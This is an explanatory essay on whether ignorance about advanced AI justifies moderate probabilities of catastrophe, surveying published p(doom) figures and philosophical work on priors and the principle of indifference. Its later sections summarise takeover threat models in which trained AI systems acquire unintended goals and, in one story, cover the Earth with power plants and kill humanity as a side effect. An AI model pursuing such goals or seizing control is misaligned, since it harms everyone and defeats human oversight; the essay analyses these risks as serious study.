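# Does ignorance justify moderate probabilities of AI catastrophe?

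## The inference from ignorance and the published estimates

Researchers, forecasters and company executives have published estimates of the probability that advanced artificial intelligence will end in catastrophe for humanity, and these estimates range from almost 0 to almost 1. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term began among readers of LessWrong, an internet forum on reasoning and AI, and reached the press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several well-known computer scientists began to warn of human extinction.

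Many of those who give a number also admit that they have no good method for producing it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People who agree about this ignorance still disagree about what to conclude from it. One common line of reasoning has three steps:

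1. We are deeply uncertain how advanced AI will turn out.
2. A probability close to 0 or to 1 requires strong knowledge.
3. So the probability of catastrophe must be moderate.

*How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, a LessWrong post from June 2023, makes nearly the same argument. It describes the study of AI's dangers as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that the field has no shared theory or methods yet. The poster could not see how anyone in such a field could be very sure of doom or of safety, and later in the discussion accepted anything from 10% to 90% as reasonable. Hinton gave similar reasoning on the BBC in September 2026. He said that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) that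 he also said nobody knows how to estimate the risk and that a figure of only 1% would be silly.

The trouble is that step 1 also serves as the starting point for quite different conclusions. Five views share it:

- The moderate view: where knowledge is poor, credence belongs well away from both 0 and 1.
- The high view: most of the ways things could go are bad for people, so not knowing which will happen makes catastrophe likely.
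- The low view: unprecedented catastrophes almost never happen, so without strong evidence the probability should start very low.
- The range view: the evidence is too thin to single out one number and supports only an interval.
- The no-number view: such estimates have no basis, and nobody should use them to guide policy.

Two replies to the 2023 question used similar analogies but reached different conclusions. One respondent imagined an airliner that has lost every control except the throttle. The pilot does not know where the plane will come down, but knows that it will, and that few of the possible landings are good. Another answered that a ship nobody can steer just bobs harmlessly. Both vehicles are out of control and both crews are ignorant, so the difference comes from the respondents' background beliefs about what usually happens to such vehicles, not from ignorance.

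The dispute became public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Manx Radio reports that the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter asking the prime minister for an international treaty on AI. Axios observes that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, but that hardly anyone outside would board a plane at those odds.

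### The terms of the argument

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain. The "probability" in step 3 has to be a credence, because ignorance doesn't change the world. A coin with two heads still always lands heads when its owner forgets which coin it is. One respondent to the 2023 question insisted on this point, arguing that if most futures in fact lead to extinction, a high estimate is correct whatever the state of the science.

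A moderate probability here means one between roughly 10% and 90%. In August 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, discussed a scenario in which transformative AI arrives very soon. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%.

A prior is the probability someone assigns to a claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. A doctor who knows that one in a hundred patients with a certain cough has pneumonia starts at 1% and revises that figure after seeing the X-ray.

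A partition divides the possibilities into cases that do not overlap and together cover everything. Someone who knows only that her neighbour has a pet could divide the possibilities into "a cat" and "not a cat", or into "a cat", "a dog", "a bird" and "anything else". If she follows the principle of indifference, which recommends giving equal credence to cases she cannot tell apart, her credence that the pet is a cat will be one half on the first partition and one quarter on the second.

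Deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model or even the possible outcomes. Someone rolling a die knows the outcomes and the odds, and someone buying a used car knows roughly what can break and can look up how often it does. But someone wondering how a newborn will earn her living at forty cannot even list the possibilities, because some of the jobs do not exist yet. According to Step 1, uncertainty about advanced AI is of this last kind.

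Step 2 has a real mathematical basis, but it contains less than it seems to. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and evidence multiplies those odds. To get from 10% to 90%, evidence must raise the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. To get from 0.01% to 1%, it must raise them from 1:9,999 to 1:99, a factor of 101. One respondent on LessWrong used this comparison to argue that 10% and 90% are closer together than people suppose, and that going from negligible to merely possible is the bigger change.

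Someone with a moderate prior does need strong evidence to reach an extreme probability. By the same arithmetic, someone whose prior is one in ten thousand needs strong evidence to reach a moderate probability and can stay at the extreme without any. Step 2 is therefore true only for people with a moderate prior, and the three-step argument gives no reason to have one. The high and low views start from a different prior, and according to the remaining two, ignorance does not supply a single usable prior.

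### Uncertainty about the outcome and about the estimate

"We don't know" can express uncertainty about what will happen or about what credence one ought to have.

Before the first toss, a person might reasonably give heads a credence of one half both for a coin fresh from the mint and for a visibly bent one. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, her credence for the minted coin hardly changes. For the bent coin, if she began by treating every degree of bias as equally likely, her credence in heads on the next toss rises to 11/12, or about 92%. She was equally uncertain about the first toss of each coin, but her credence for the bent coin was much easier to change with evidence.

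Published estimates of AI catastrophe resemble the bent coin. A forecaster's number can change a lot even when they have learned little about AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has led teams at OpenAI and elsewhere, wrote in 2023 that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days, and that readers should treat his figures as having half a significant figure. Hinton said in June 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, but that his estimate fell to 10–20% once he took other people's views into account.

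However, an unreliable estimate need not be a moderate one. A pharmacologist may have no idea whether a rare side effect affects one patient in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, but every rate she takes seriously is tiny. The unreliability of an estimate justifies treating the outcome as something like a toss-up only if some of the credible estimates are high.

Some of the numbers may not be estimates in this sense. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's figure rests on neither science nor research, and that it isn't scientific just because a scientist said it. Hinton replied the next month, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), that he was not predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious has a real chance of happening, and said that nobody would get into a car if they heard it had a 10% chance of rolling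 over. This justifies the number as a warning but gives little reason to treat it as a measurement. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to use 10–20% in a calculation.

### What the published figures measure

The most widely circulated estimates differ by a factor of thousands. Yann LeCun, formerly the head of AI research at Meta, is at the low end. He calls extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive" in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave his current figure at a conference when asked directly for his p(doom), according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are at the high end. The only dated figure for Yudkowsky is an old, second-hand one from Scott Alexander's *Why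 I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), which gives it as a guess at what Yudkowsky thinks. Undated lists now put him above 95%.

The table also includes the largest attempt to ask the field as a whole, a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The "earlier" column records past estimates.

| Who | Latest figure | Event | Time horizon | Earlier figure | Reported by |
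|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Near 0; no number (May 2026) | Human extinction | None given | Below 0.01% (April 2024) | Axios |
| AI researchers | Mean 14.4%, median 5% (2023) | Extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 100 years | – | AI Impacts |
| Hubinger | Above 10% (September 2026) | AI kills all humans | 10 years | – | Axios |
| Hinton | 10–20% (October 2026) | Human extinction | Coming decades | 10%, "catastrophic" consequences (2023) | 凤凰网 |
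| Christiano | 4% and 15% (September 2026) | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year and 3 years | 22% takeover; 46% future irreversibly damaged (2023) | Christiano himself |
| Amodei | 25% (September 2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Also quoted at 10–25% | Axios |
| Yudkowsky | Above 90% (March 2023) | Human extinction | None given | – | *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer* |
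| Yampolskiy | 99.99% (quoted September 2026) | "Doom", not defined | None given | – | Axios |

The third column of the table shows that the estimates in the second are answers to different questions. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate catastrophic risks, which strike about a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential risks, from which humanity never recovers its full potential. Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also include futures in which people survive but are permanently stuck in a drastically worse condition, unable to develop a civilisation. They note that p(doom) typically refers to extinction within this century, which is a much narrower event.

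How much the choice of event matters is easiest to see in one person's numbers. In 2023 Christiano answered several versions of the question side by side:

- an AI takeover, meaning a world that AI systems govern without sharing human values or caring much about helping people: 22%
- most humans dying within ten years of the first AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete: 20%
- humanity irreversibly damaging its future within those ten years: 46%

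The last figure is the sum of the 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia. Around the same time, The Independent reported that Christiano saw a "50/50 chance of doom" once AI reached human level, and Alexander's list had him at 10–20%. A reader who saw only one of these figures could have taken Christiano for an optimist or a pessimist, depending on which one it was.

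Time horizons cause the same sort of confusion. Christiano's 15% estimate from 2026 covers a three-year period and a narrower event than his 46% estimate from 2023, so the lower number doesn't show that he has become less worried. He published it to explain why he now considers the danger acute. Conditions matter too. Hubinger's figure concerns a superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. He calls the risk from today's models low, in a remark quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

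The survey is less vague about its event. Its mean answer of 14.4% falls inside the moderate band, but its median is 5%, so at least half of the researchers gave answers below the band, and a minority with high answers pulled the mean up. If uncertainty about AI required moderate credences, at least half of the surveyed researchers gave answers that were too low. They may be overconfident, or they may have started from a low prior and found the evidence too weak to move them. The survey figures are consistent with both explanations.

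One last source of error is subtraction. People often turn an estimate of success into an estimate of catastrophe by taking it away from 100%, and this works only if the two cases form a partition. Consider "alignment succeeds" and "humanity survives", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue goals that fit human interests. Suppose a researcher gives the first a credence of 60%. The other 40% belongs to "alignment fails", and it would be a mistake to report it as her probability of extinction. People may survive a failure: in Christiano's 2023 figures, most humans die in only about half of AI takeovers. People may also perish after a success, if somebody orders an obedient AI to design a pathogen. If she thinks that humanity dies out in half of the failures and in 5% of the successes, her credence in extinction is

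0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23,

a little over half of what the subtraction gave.

Amodei's public statement has a related problem. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* quotes him as also giving a "75% chance that things go really, really well". Taken literally, these figures leave no probability for a mediocre future, though he was speaking on stage and probably did not mean them literally. But the 75% doesn't support a forecast of flourishing, just as the survey's median doesn't support a 95% forecast of a good outcome, because a world without extinction or permanent disempowerment can still contain terrible wars and long dictatorships.

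## The view that ignorance favours probabilities near the middle

Scott Alexander (2023) argues in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that total uncertainty about a claim means a credence of 50%. His example is the question of whether bloxors are greeblic. Neither word means anything, so there is no more reason to answer yes than no. Anyone who gives another number, he says, can't be working from uncertainty alone and has to present a specific case for it. Alexander was replying on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that people should press ahead with it.

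Some readers feel that a person who knows nothing about bloxors has no business naming a number at all. Alexander's answer, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), is to compare three cases:

- a fair coin
- a coin that is probably biased, though nobody knows towards which side
- something that may not be a coin at all, such as a die, a roulette wheel or a presidential election, whose results somebody has sorted into two groups and named "heads" and "tails" without revealing which is which

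The probability of heads is 50% in each case, although the bettor knows a lot about the fair coin and almost nothing about the mystery process. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of information behind it, which people can ask about separately.

That seems right, and it removes one objection to putting a number on AI catastrophe. But on balance it weakens the three-step argument. If a probability doesn't measure information, then having little information is no reason to choose a middling one. Alexander himself gives a counterexample. He assigns a probability of 0.001% to the claim that vaccines cause autism, which dozens of excellent studies have examined. He is willing to assign the same probability to the claim that drinking monkey blood causes autism, which no study has examined, because nobody has ever proposed it and it would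 be weird if it were true. Step 2 of the argument was that a probability close to 0 requires strong knowledge, but this one requires only a general sense of how rarely an arbitrary substance causes an arbitrary condition.

The bettor also knows more about the mystery process than she seems to. Suppose one group of results comes up 99% of the time. She doesn't know whether that group is called "heads" or "tails", so her credence in heads is half of 99% plus half of 1%, which is 50%. She would get the same answer whatever the process was, because the names are hidden. The names aren't hidden in the case of AI, because "catastrophe" refers to a particular kind of outcome, which people can compare with what they know about machines, companies, governments and the survival of species.

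Alexander accepts most of this. He writes that zero knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world would mean a probability of 50%, and that people find this absurd because they know quite a lot. In 2023 he put the probability of human extinction from AI at 33%, and in the 2024 essay he put the probability of extinction before 2100 at 20%. So he defends 50% only as a starting point. The moderate view also needs to explain why the probability shouldn't move far from 50%.

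### Doubt about one's own argument

The best candidate is the possibility of error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. A reader who adopts that number makes a mistake, because it holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

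P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A). The reader has to estimate the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is (the fallback). Ord and colleagues set both at one in a thousand in their example. The total probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

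One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found about 11% of the statistical results to be flawed. They also say that a sound argument needs an adequate background theory, an adequate model built on that theory, and correct calculations. Someone who is 90% confident in each part, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 73% confident in the whole argument (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). It is hard to see how anyone could be much more confident than that in an argument about superintelligent AI, since the field has no agreed theory.

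Apply the formula to two people with extreme views of AI. One has an argument that catastrophe is 99% likely and the other has an argument that it is 0.01% likely. Each admits a 10% chance of being wrong somewhere, and each would fall back on 50%:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05009

The pessimist drops from 99% to about 94%, and the optimist rises from 0.01% to about 5%, which is 500 times as high. This makes the most extreme published figures harder to defend. With a fallback of 50%, Yampolskiy could hold his 99.99%, and LeCun his earlier "below 0.01%", only if each allowed at most a 1 in 5,000 chance that his reasoning is flawed.

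However, the fallback of 50% assumes the very thing in dispute. The fallback is the credence someone would have without the argument, and people disagree about AI largely because they disagree about that. The results for other fallbacks, still with a 10% chance of a flaw, are quite different:

| Probability if the argument is sound | Fallback 0.1% | Fallback 50% | Fallback 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
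| 0.01% | 0.02% | 5% | 9% |
| 99% | 89% | 94% | 98% |

Doubt pulls an estimate towards the fallback, which need not be 50%. An engineer who finds a mistake in the proof that a bridge will stand still thinks it more likely to stand than fall, because most bridges stand and most builders leave a margin of safety. Ord and colleagues chose a fallback of one in a thousand for a similar reason, since the disaster they imagined was highly unlikely whether or not the argument against it worked. They also point out that doubt lowers very high estimates just as it raises very low ones.

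Even with a 50% fallback, a 10% chance of a flaw in their arguments moves neither person into the moderate band. The optimist reaches 10% only by allowing a 20% chance of a flaw, and the pessimist comes down to 90% only by allowing about 18%. Those are reasonable amounts of doubt for arguments about AI, but they produce a moderate probability only if the fallback is itself moderate.

Some people draw a weaker conclusion from model error. They doubt every particular story of AI catastrophe but keep a general worry of a per cent or so, apparently assuming that no probability in such an uncertain field could be lower. The essay *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects that probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. The chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. This is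 a fair objection to a universal minimum, but the calculation relies on knowing that the coins are fair and the tosses are independent. If there is a 1% chance that all the coins are two-headed, the chance of all heads is at least 1%, however many coins there are. Extremely low probabilities are reasonable where people understand the system well enough to rule out such possibilities. The disagreement about AI is partly about how well people understand it.

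### Dividing up the possibilities

The usual reason for treating 50% as the natural fallback is the principle of indifference, the rule behind the example of the neighbour's pet. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and warned as soon as he had stated it that it "may lead to paradoxical and even contradictory conclusions".

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has collected many of the paradoxes. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) retells one of Keynes's, which works like the pet example. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and nobody knows which, so the probability that he comes from France is one third. If Ireland and Great Britain are grouped as the British Isles, that probability becomes one half.

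Assigning one half out of ignorance can also produce inconsistent probabilities. Norton's *Problems for Probability* gives another of Keynes's examples, a book that nobody has seen. There is no more reason to think its cover is red than to think it isn't, so red gets a probability of one half. The same reasoning gives one half to black and one half to blue. The cover can't be more than one of these colours, so the three probabilities shouldn't sum to more than 1, but they sum to 3/2.

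A natural response is to apply the principle only to the finest division of the possibilities. This works for two tossed coins. They can show no heads, one head or two heads, but one head can happen in two ways, so the finest division has four cases, each with a probability of one quarter. As Norton points out, though, these cases are equally likely because we know the coins were tossed fairly. If the two coins are lying in a collector's display case, one probably shows heads and the other tails, because collectors like to show both sides. Many questions also have no finest division. Any band of colours can be split into narrower bands without end, and the relative widths of the bands depend on whether we measure wavelength or frequency. The bands from 400 to 500 and from 600 to 700 nanometres are equally wide in wavelength, but the first is more than twice as wide in frequency.

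Richard von Mises's puzzle of the wine and the water is harder to escape. In the version Norton uses, a glass holds a mixture of the two, with at most twice as much of either as of the other. The ratio of water to wine then lies between 1/2 and 2. If someone spreads her credence evenly over that range, she gives two thirds to the part from 1 to 2, where there is more water than wine. But the ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2. If she spreads her credence evenly over that ratio instead, the mixtures with more water than wine lie between 1/2 and 1 and get only one third. One could perhaps escape the Frenchman example by insisting that the British Isles are not a country. Here the two ratios are symmetrical, so nothing about either makes it the right one to use.

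Estimates of AI catastrophe have the same problem. If the only cases are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", indifference gives catastrophe a probability of 50%. Splitting catastrophe into human extinction and permanent disempowerment makes two of the three cases bad, which gives 67%. Splitting "no catastrophe" instead into flourishing, stagnation and a disaster from which people recover gives 25%. In general, b bad cases and g good ones give b/(b + g), which can be any fraction between 0 and 1. A list of 99 tolerable futures and one terrible one gives 1%. Alexander rejects that last calculation because nobody can assume that a hundred scenarios on a list are equally specific or equally likely. He is right, but his objection also applies to the two-case list that gives 50%.

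Some arguments favour one division over another. A commenter on the forum post *On Having No Clue* imagines somebody who tosses a coin and tosses it again only if it lands heads. There are three possible sequences, and it makes sense to give the single tails one half and each of the other two a quarter. If a screen instead shows one of three recorded videos, one for each sequence, it makes more sense to give each video a third. So splitting a case doesn't change its total probability when the split represents a later event, as the second toss does. One could argue that an AI takeover works like the coin, because people first lose control and then the AI either kills them or doesn't. In that case catastrophe stays at 50% however many varieties of it there are. But this argument relies on a causal story about AI, and a person who can tell that story knows something about how events will unfold.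 The story also doesn't explain why losing control should be like the toss of a fair coin.

A participant in *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024*, a thread on the forum The Motte, raised a related difficulty. If each of 100 bloxors has an independent 50% chance of being greeblic, the chance that 70 or more are greeblic is only about 0.004%, which is a very confident opinion for somebody who has no idea what a bloxor is. Another participant suggested treating the proportion as unknown, like the bias of a bent coin. If every proportion is equally likely, the chance of 70 or more rises to about 31%, while each bloxor still has a 50% chance of being greeblic.

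Both models are consistent, and total ignorance gives no reason to choose either. The choice can matter a great deal, because even when each event has a moderate probability, it can be nearly certain that at least one will happen. Suppose that ten companies each build a superintelligence, and that someone gives each company a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.9% if the ten cases are independent, about 91% if they share an unknown rate of failure, as with the bent coin, and 50% if they all succeed or fail together.

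Alexander answered such objections in a follow-up post for his subscribers. According to the thread on The Motte, he restricts the 50% rule to elementary claims and exempts compound ones, such as "bloxors are greeblic and bloxors are grue". One participant asked how anyone could tell that a claim is elementary without understanding its terms. But people understand "AI will cause a catastrophe" well enough to see that it is compound, since it covers every way in which AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, so the restricted rule would not apply to it.

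### Norton's account of complete ignorance

Most philosophers conclude from these paradoxes that the principle of indifference is flawed. Norton thinks the principle is close to a platitude, since people who have no reason to prefer one possibility shouldn't prefer it. He blames the paradoxes on the further assumption that a state of ignorance must be a probability distribution.

He illustrates this with a story about secret codes. A message is due to arrive as a number, and a code book lists what each number means. In book A, 6 means "sea". In book B, every number has the opposite meaning, so 6 means "not sea". Someone who knows nothing about the message learns at the last minute that the sender is using book B rather than book A. If she is really ignorant, her belief in whatever 6 means shouldn't change. So she must believe "sea" and "not sea" to the same degree, and likewise for every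 other claim that could be true or false.

The argument from the code book can't justify a probability of 50% for every claim, because those probabilities would contradict each other. Consider extinction, disempowerment, and catastrophe, meaning one or the other. By the argument, each should get the same degree of belief as its negation, so if these degrees were probabilities, each would be one half. But extinction and disempowerment are exclusive, so the probability of catastrophe would have to be their sum, which is 1 rather than one half. Norton avoids this by giving all three the same degree of belief, which he calls I, for ignorance, and denying that I is a number that can be added. On this view, a completely ignorant person believes "extinction" exactly as much as "extinction or disempowerment".

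On this account, 50% is no better than 1% as a report of complete ignorance. Someone with a credence of 50% in catastrophe regards an even bet on it as fair, and cannot consistently give 50% to a good future as well as some probability to a third possibility. A person in Norton's state of ignorance has no opinion about any such bet. She also cannot revise her ignorance with evidence in the usual way, because that means multiplying prior odds by the strength of the evidence, and she has no prior odds.

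Giving up probabilities would leave a completely ignorant person with very little to act on, and Norton himself asks his students whether it is too severe a response. His result also covers only complete ignorance, and nobody is completely ignorant about AI. Anyone who can define human extinction already knows that it hasn't happened yet. But this second objection doesn't support the moderate view, because Norton allows people to assign equal probabilities when they know enough to identify the right partition of the possibilities. On his account, complete ignorance justifies no probability at all, and any probability that partly ignorant people assign depends on what they do know.

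### What the defences of indifference require

Several writers have tried to rescue the principle, and each rescue works only for someone who has a particular kind of knowledge.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued from symmetry in *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973). His basic rule is that someone who has the same knowledge about two problems should assign them the same probabilities. If a problem looks the same after a change, such as a swap of labels or a shift in position, the answer shouldn't change either. Sometimes this is enough to determine a single answer. Jaynes used it to choose among three answers to Joseph Bertrand's puzzle about the random chord of a circle, and then confirmed his choice by tossing straws at a circle on the floor.

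Symmetry also helps with the wine and water problem. If the ratio lies between 1/2 and 2, swapping the words "wine" and "water" leaves the problem unchanged. So "more water than wine" must have the same probability as "more wine than water", which is one half (ignoring an exact tie). This justifies 50%, but only because we know that the limits are the same for both liquids. In von Mises's original version, the ratio runs from 1 to 2, so the swap changes the problem and the argument fails. Jaynes also admitted, in a passage that Norton quotes, that when a problem leaves too much unsaid, so many symmetries apply that no solution can satisfy them all.

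This method gives 50% for AI catastrophe only if the problem looks the same when "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" are swapped. The swap changes the problem, because humanity has survived every technology so far, a catastrophe would need particular things to happen, and many powerful people are trying to prevent one. Perhaps AI is so unlike earlier technologies that its dangers outweigh these considerations. But then the considerations on the two sides would be different in kind, and someone would have to weigh them to reach a probability.

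Roger White's defence, as Greg Novack presents it in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference* (2010), starts from a factory that makes square plates with sides of up to 2 inches. We seem to have no more reason to expect a side under 1 inch than a side over 1 inch, so each gets a probability of one half. We also seem to have no reason to prefer any of four ranges of area (0 to 1 square inch, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4), so each gets a quarter. But a plate with a side under 1 inch always has an area under 1 square inch, and vice versa, so the two can't have different probabilities.

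White keeps the principle and denies that both sets of cases are tied. The same reasoning works for AI. Suppose the evidence favours neither catastrophe nor its absence, and also favours none of extinction, disempowerment and no catastrophe over the others. Then catastrophe is as well supported as no catastrophe, and no catastrophe is as well supported as extinction, so catastrophe is only as well supported as extinction. That can't be right, because catastrophe includes disempowerment as well as extinction. At least one of the supposed ties must be false.

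This may save the principle from refutation, although Meacham, in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, argues that the defence fails. But it doesn't show which tie to give up. A defender of 50% has to show that catastrophe and no catastrophe are the pair that is really tied, and needs some evidence about AI to do it. Novack adds that White's solution is itself odd, because the visitor to the factory must have more reason to expect one size of plate than another even though she knows nothing relevant about the plates. White has a separate argument, which *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008) reports, that someone with no clue about a claim should have a credence of exactly one half instead of one spread over an interval. Applied to every such claim, this rule brings back the problem of the book, which would be given a probability of one half of being red, one half of being black and one half of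 being blue.

Novack concedes more in his own defence of the principle. He agrees that a person with no reason to favour either of two claims shouldn't lean towards either, but he denies that the person must give them equal probabilities. The person may instead have no opinion about which is more likely. He also denies that this balance must carry over from one comparison to the next. For example, a witness to a robbery who is shown a line of a thousand colour swatches may have no more reason to pick any swatch than the one next to it, and still have good reason to prefer the first to the last. Novack can therefore keep every tie in the square factory without contradiction. But his version of the principle no longer leads to 50%, or to any other probability, so having no opinion about the future of AI, in his sense, doesn't commit someone to a probability between 10% and 90%.

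Williamson (2018) gives a more practical defence of the principle, arguing that someone who wants to minimise her worst-case expected loss should follow it. For example, suppose a forecaster's penalty is the square of the gap between her forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% gives a penalty of 0.25 either way. A forecast of 10% gives a penalty of only 0.01 if the event doesn't happen, but 0.81 if it does. If she cares only about the worst case, 50% is the safest forecast.

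But she needs to know in advance which outcomes she will be scored on. If she has to divide her forecast among extinction, disempowerment and no catastrophe, and is penalised for her error on each, the safest forecast is one third for each, which puts catastrophe back at 67%. It is also unclear why she should prepare for the worst case instead of the likely one, since a doctor who gave every rare disease a probability of 50% to limit her worst possible error would endanger her patients.

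### How much depends on starting at 50%

None of this rules out 50% as a convention. People could agree to start there, expecting the evidence to move them soon, which is close to what Alexander recommends. A probability of 50% is odds of 1:1, so multiplying by the strength of the evidence gives final odds equal to that strength.

The convention matters less the stronger that evidence is. To go from 50% to Alexander's 20%, evidence must divide the odds by four. The same evidence would take someone who started at 67%, having split catastrophe in two, down to 33%, and someone who started at 25% down to about 8%, which is below the moderate band. So when the evidence is fairly weak, the answer depends heavily on the choice of partition, which ignorance can't justify. If the evidence divided the odds by ten thousand, the three people would end up at about 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.003%. Their starting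 points would hardly matter, and none of them would have a moderate probability.

Besides, Alexander's first piece of evidence depends on an assumption about AI. He notes that most technologies don't destroy the world and that the world has gone for aeons without being destroyed, and says that this alone "should give you a low prior". But earlier technologies are just as likely to have been harmless in a world where AI later kills everyone as in one where it doesn't. Their harmlessness lowers the odds of catastrophe only for someone who assumes that AI has something in common with them, as successive tosses of a bent coin do with each other. Under that assumption, a person who starts at 50% and then sees a hundred harmless technologies should give the next one a 1 in 102 chance, or about 1%, of destroying the world. Nearly all of that fall comes from assuming that AI is just one more toss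 of the coin, which people can dispute. Alexander himself disputes it. He thinks that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so one can't just count technologies and treat AI as a typical one.

His 20% is therefore a judgement about how far the special features of AI outweigh a long record of survival. Another person could accept everything he says about coins and bloxors, weigh the same two considerations differently, and arrive at 1% or 80%.

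## The view that ignorance makes catastrophe the likely outcome

Other people start from the same ignorance and put the probability of catastrophe far above 50%. *AGI: The Depth of Our Uncertainty*, an unfinished post on LessWrong, tries to show that our ignorance about AGI "implies near-certain doom" given the current level of work on alignment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

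The best-known defence of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI that beats every human at almost every mental task) with methods and knowledge anything like today's. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

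### Few goals leave room for people

A training algorithm produces a modern AI's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until the system does well on its tasks. Engineers set up the numbers but don't write the behaviour line by line, and nobody can look at the finished numbers and tell what the system will do in every situation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to produce systems with goals, in the modest sense that a chess program has the goal of winning when it defends its pieces and lays traps.

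An AI's good performance doesn't show what its goal is. The book's website describes an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may have come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks from its owner, or bright colours. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, and the differences would show only later, if the AI became much smarter and had more options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream.

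They think most of the goals that could arise this way have no place for people. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the same website, describes human extinction as a side effect of an AI pursuing something that looks pointless to us. In the book's main story, an AI covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, which doesn't require it to hate anybody.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that it is often easy to predict an end state but impossible to predict the path to it, and they don't claim to know how events will unfold. In a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they give two examples. A lottery player will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers the player will choose or which will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later.

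These examples show that we can make a confident forecast despite a great deal of ignorance, but both forecasts rely on knowledge of the process. We know that the lottery draws its numbers fairly from millions of combinations and that hot water melts ice. The molecules of an ice cube in a freezer are just as hard to track, yet that ice cube doesn't melt. To use the analogy, one has to know that building a superintelligence is more like putting ice in hot water than putting it in a freezer.

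*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, a LessWrong post, makes a more practical version of the argument using computer security. Suppose the person in charge of a company's software thinks it is almost certainly insecure, and a colleague objects that this could be wrong because nobody fully understands the system. The post argues that this is hardly reassuring, because engineers who don't understand their own system should expect it to have holes. It contrasts activities that succeed by default, like modern aviation, with those that fail by default, like running a new program for the first time. Fixing one bug in a new program doesn't help much if a second bug is enough to crash it.

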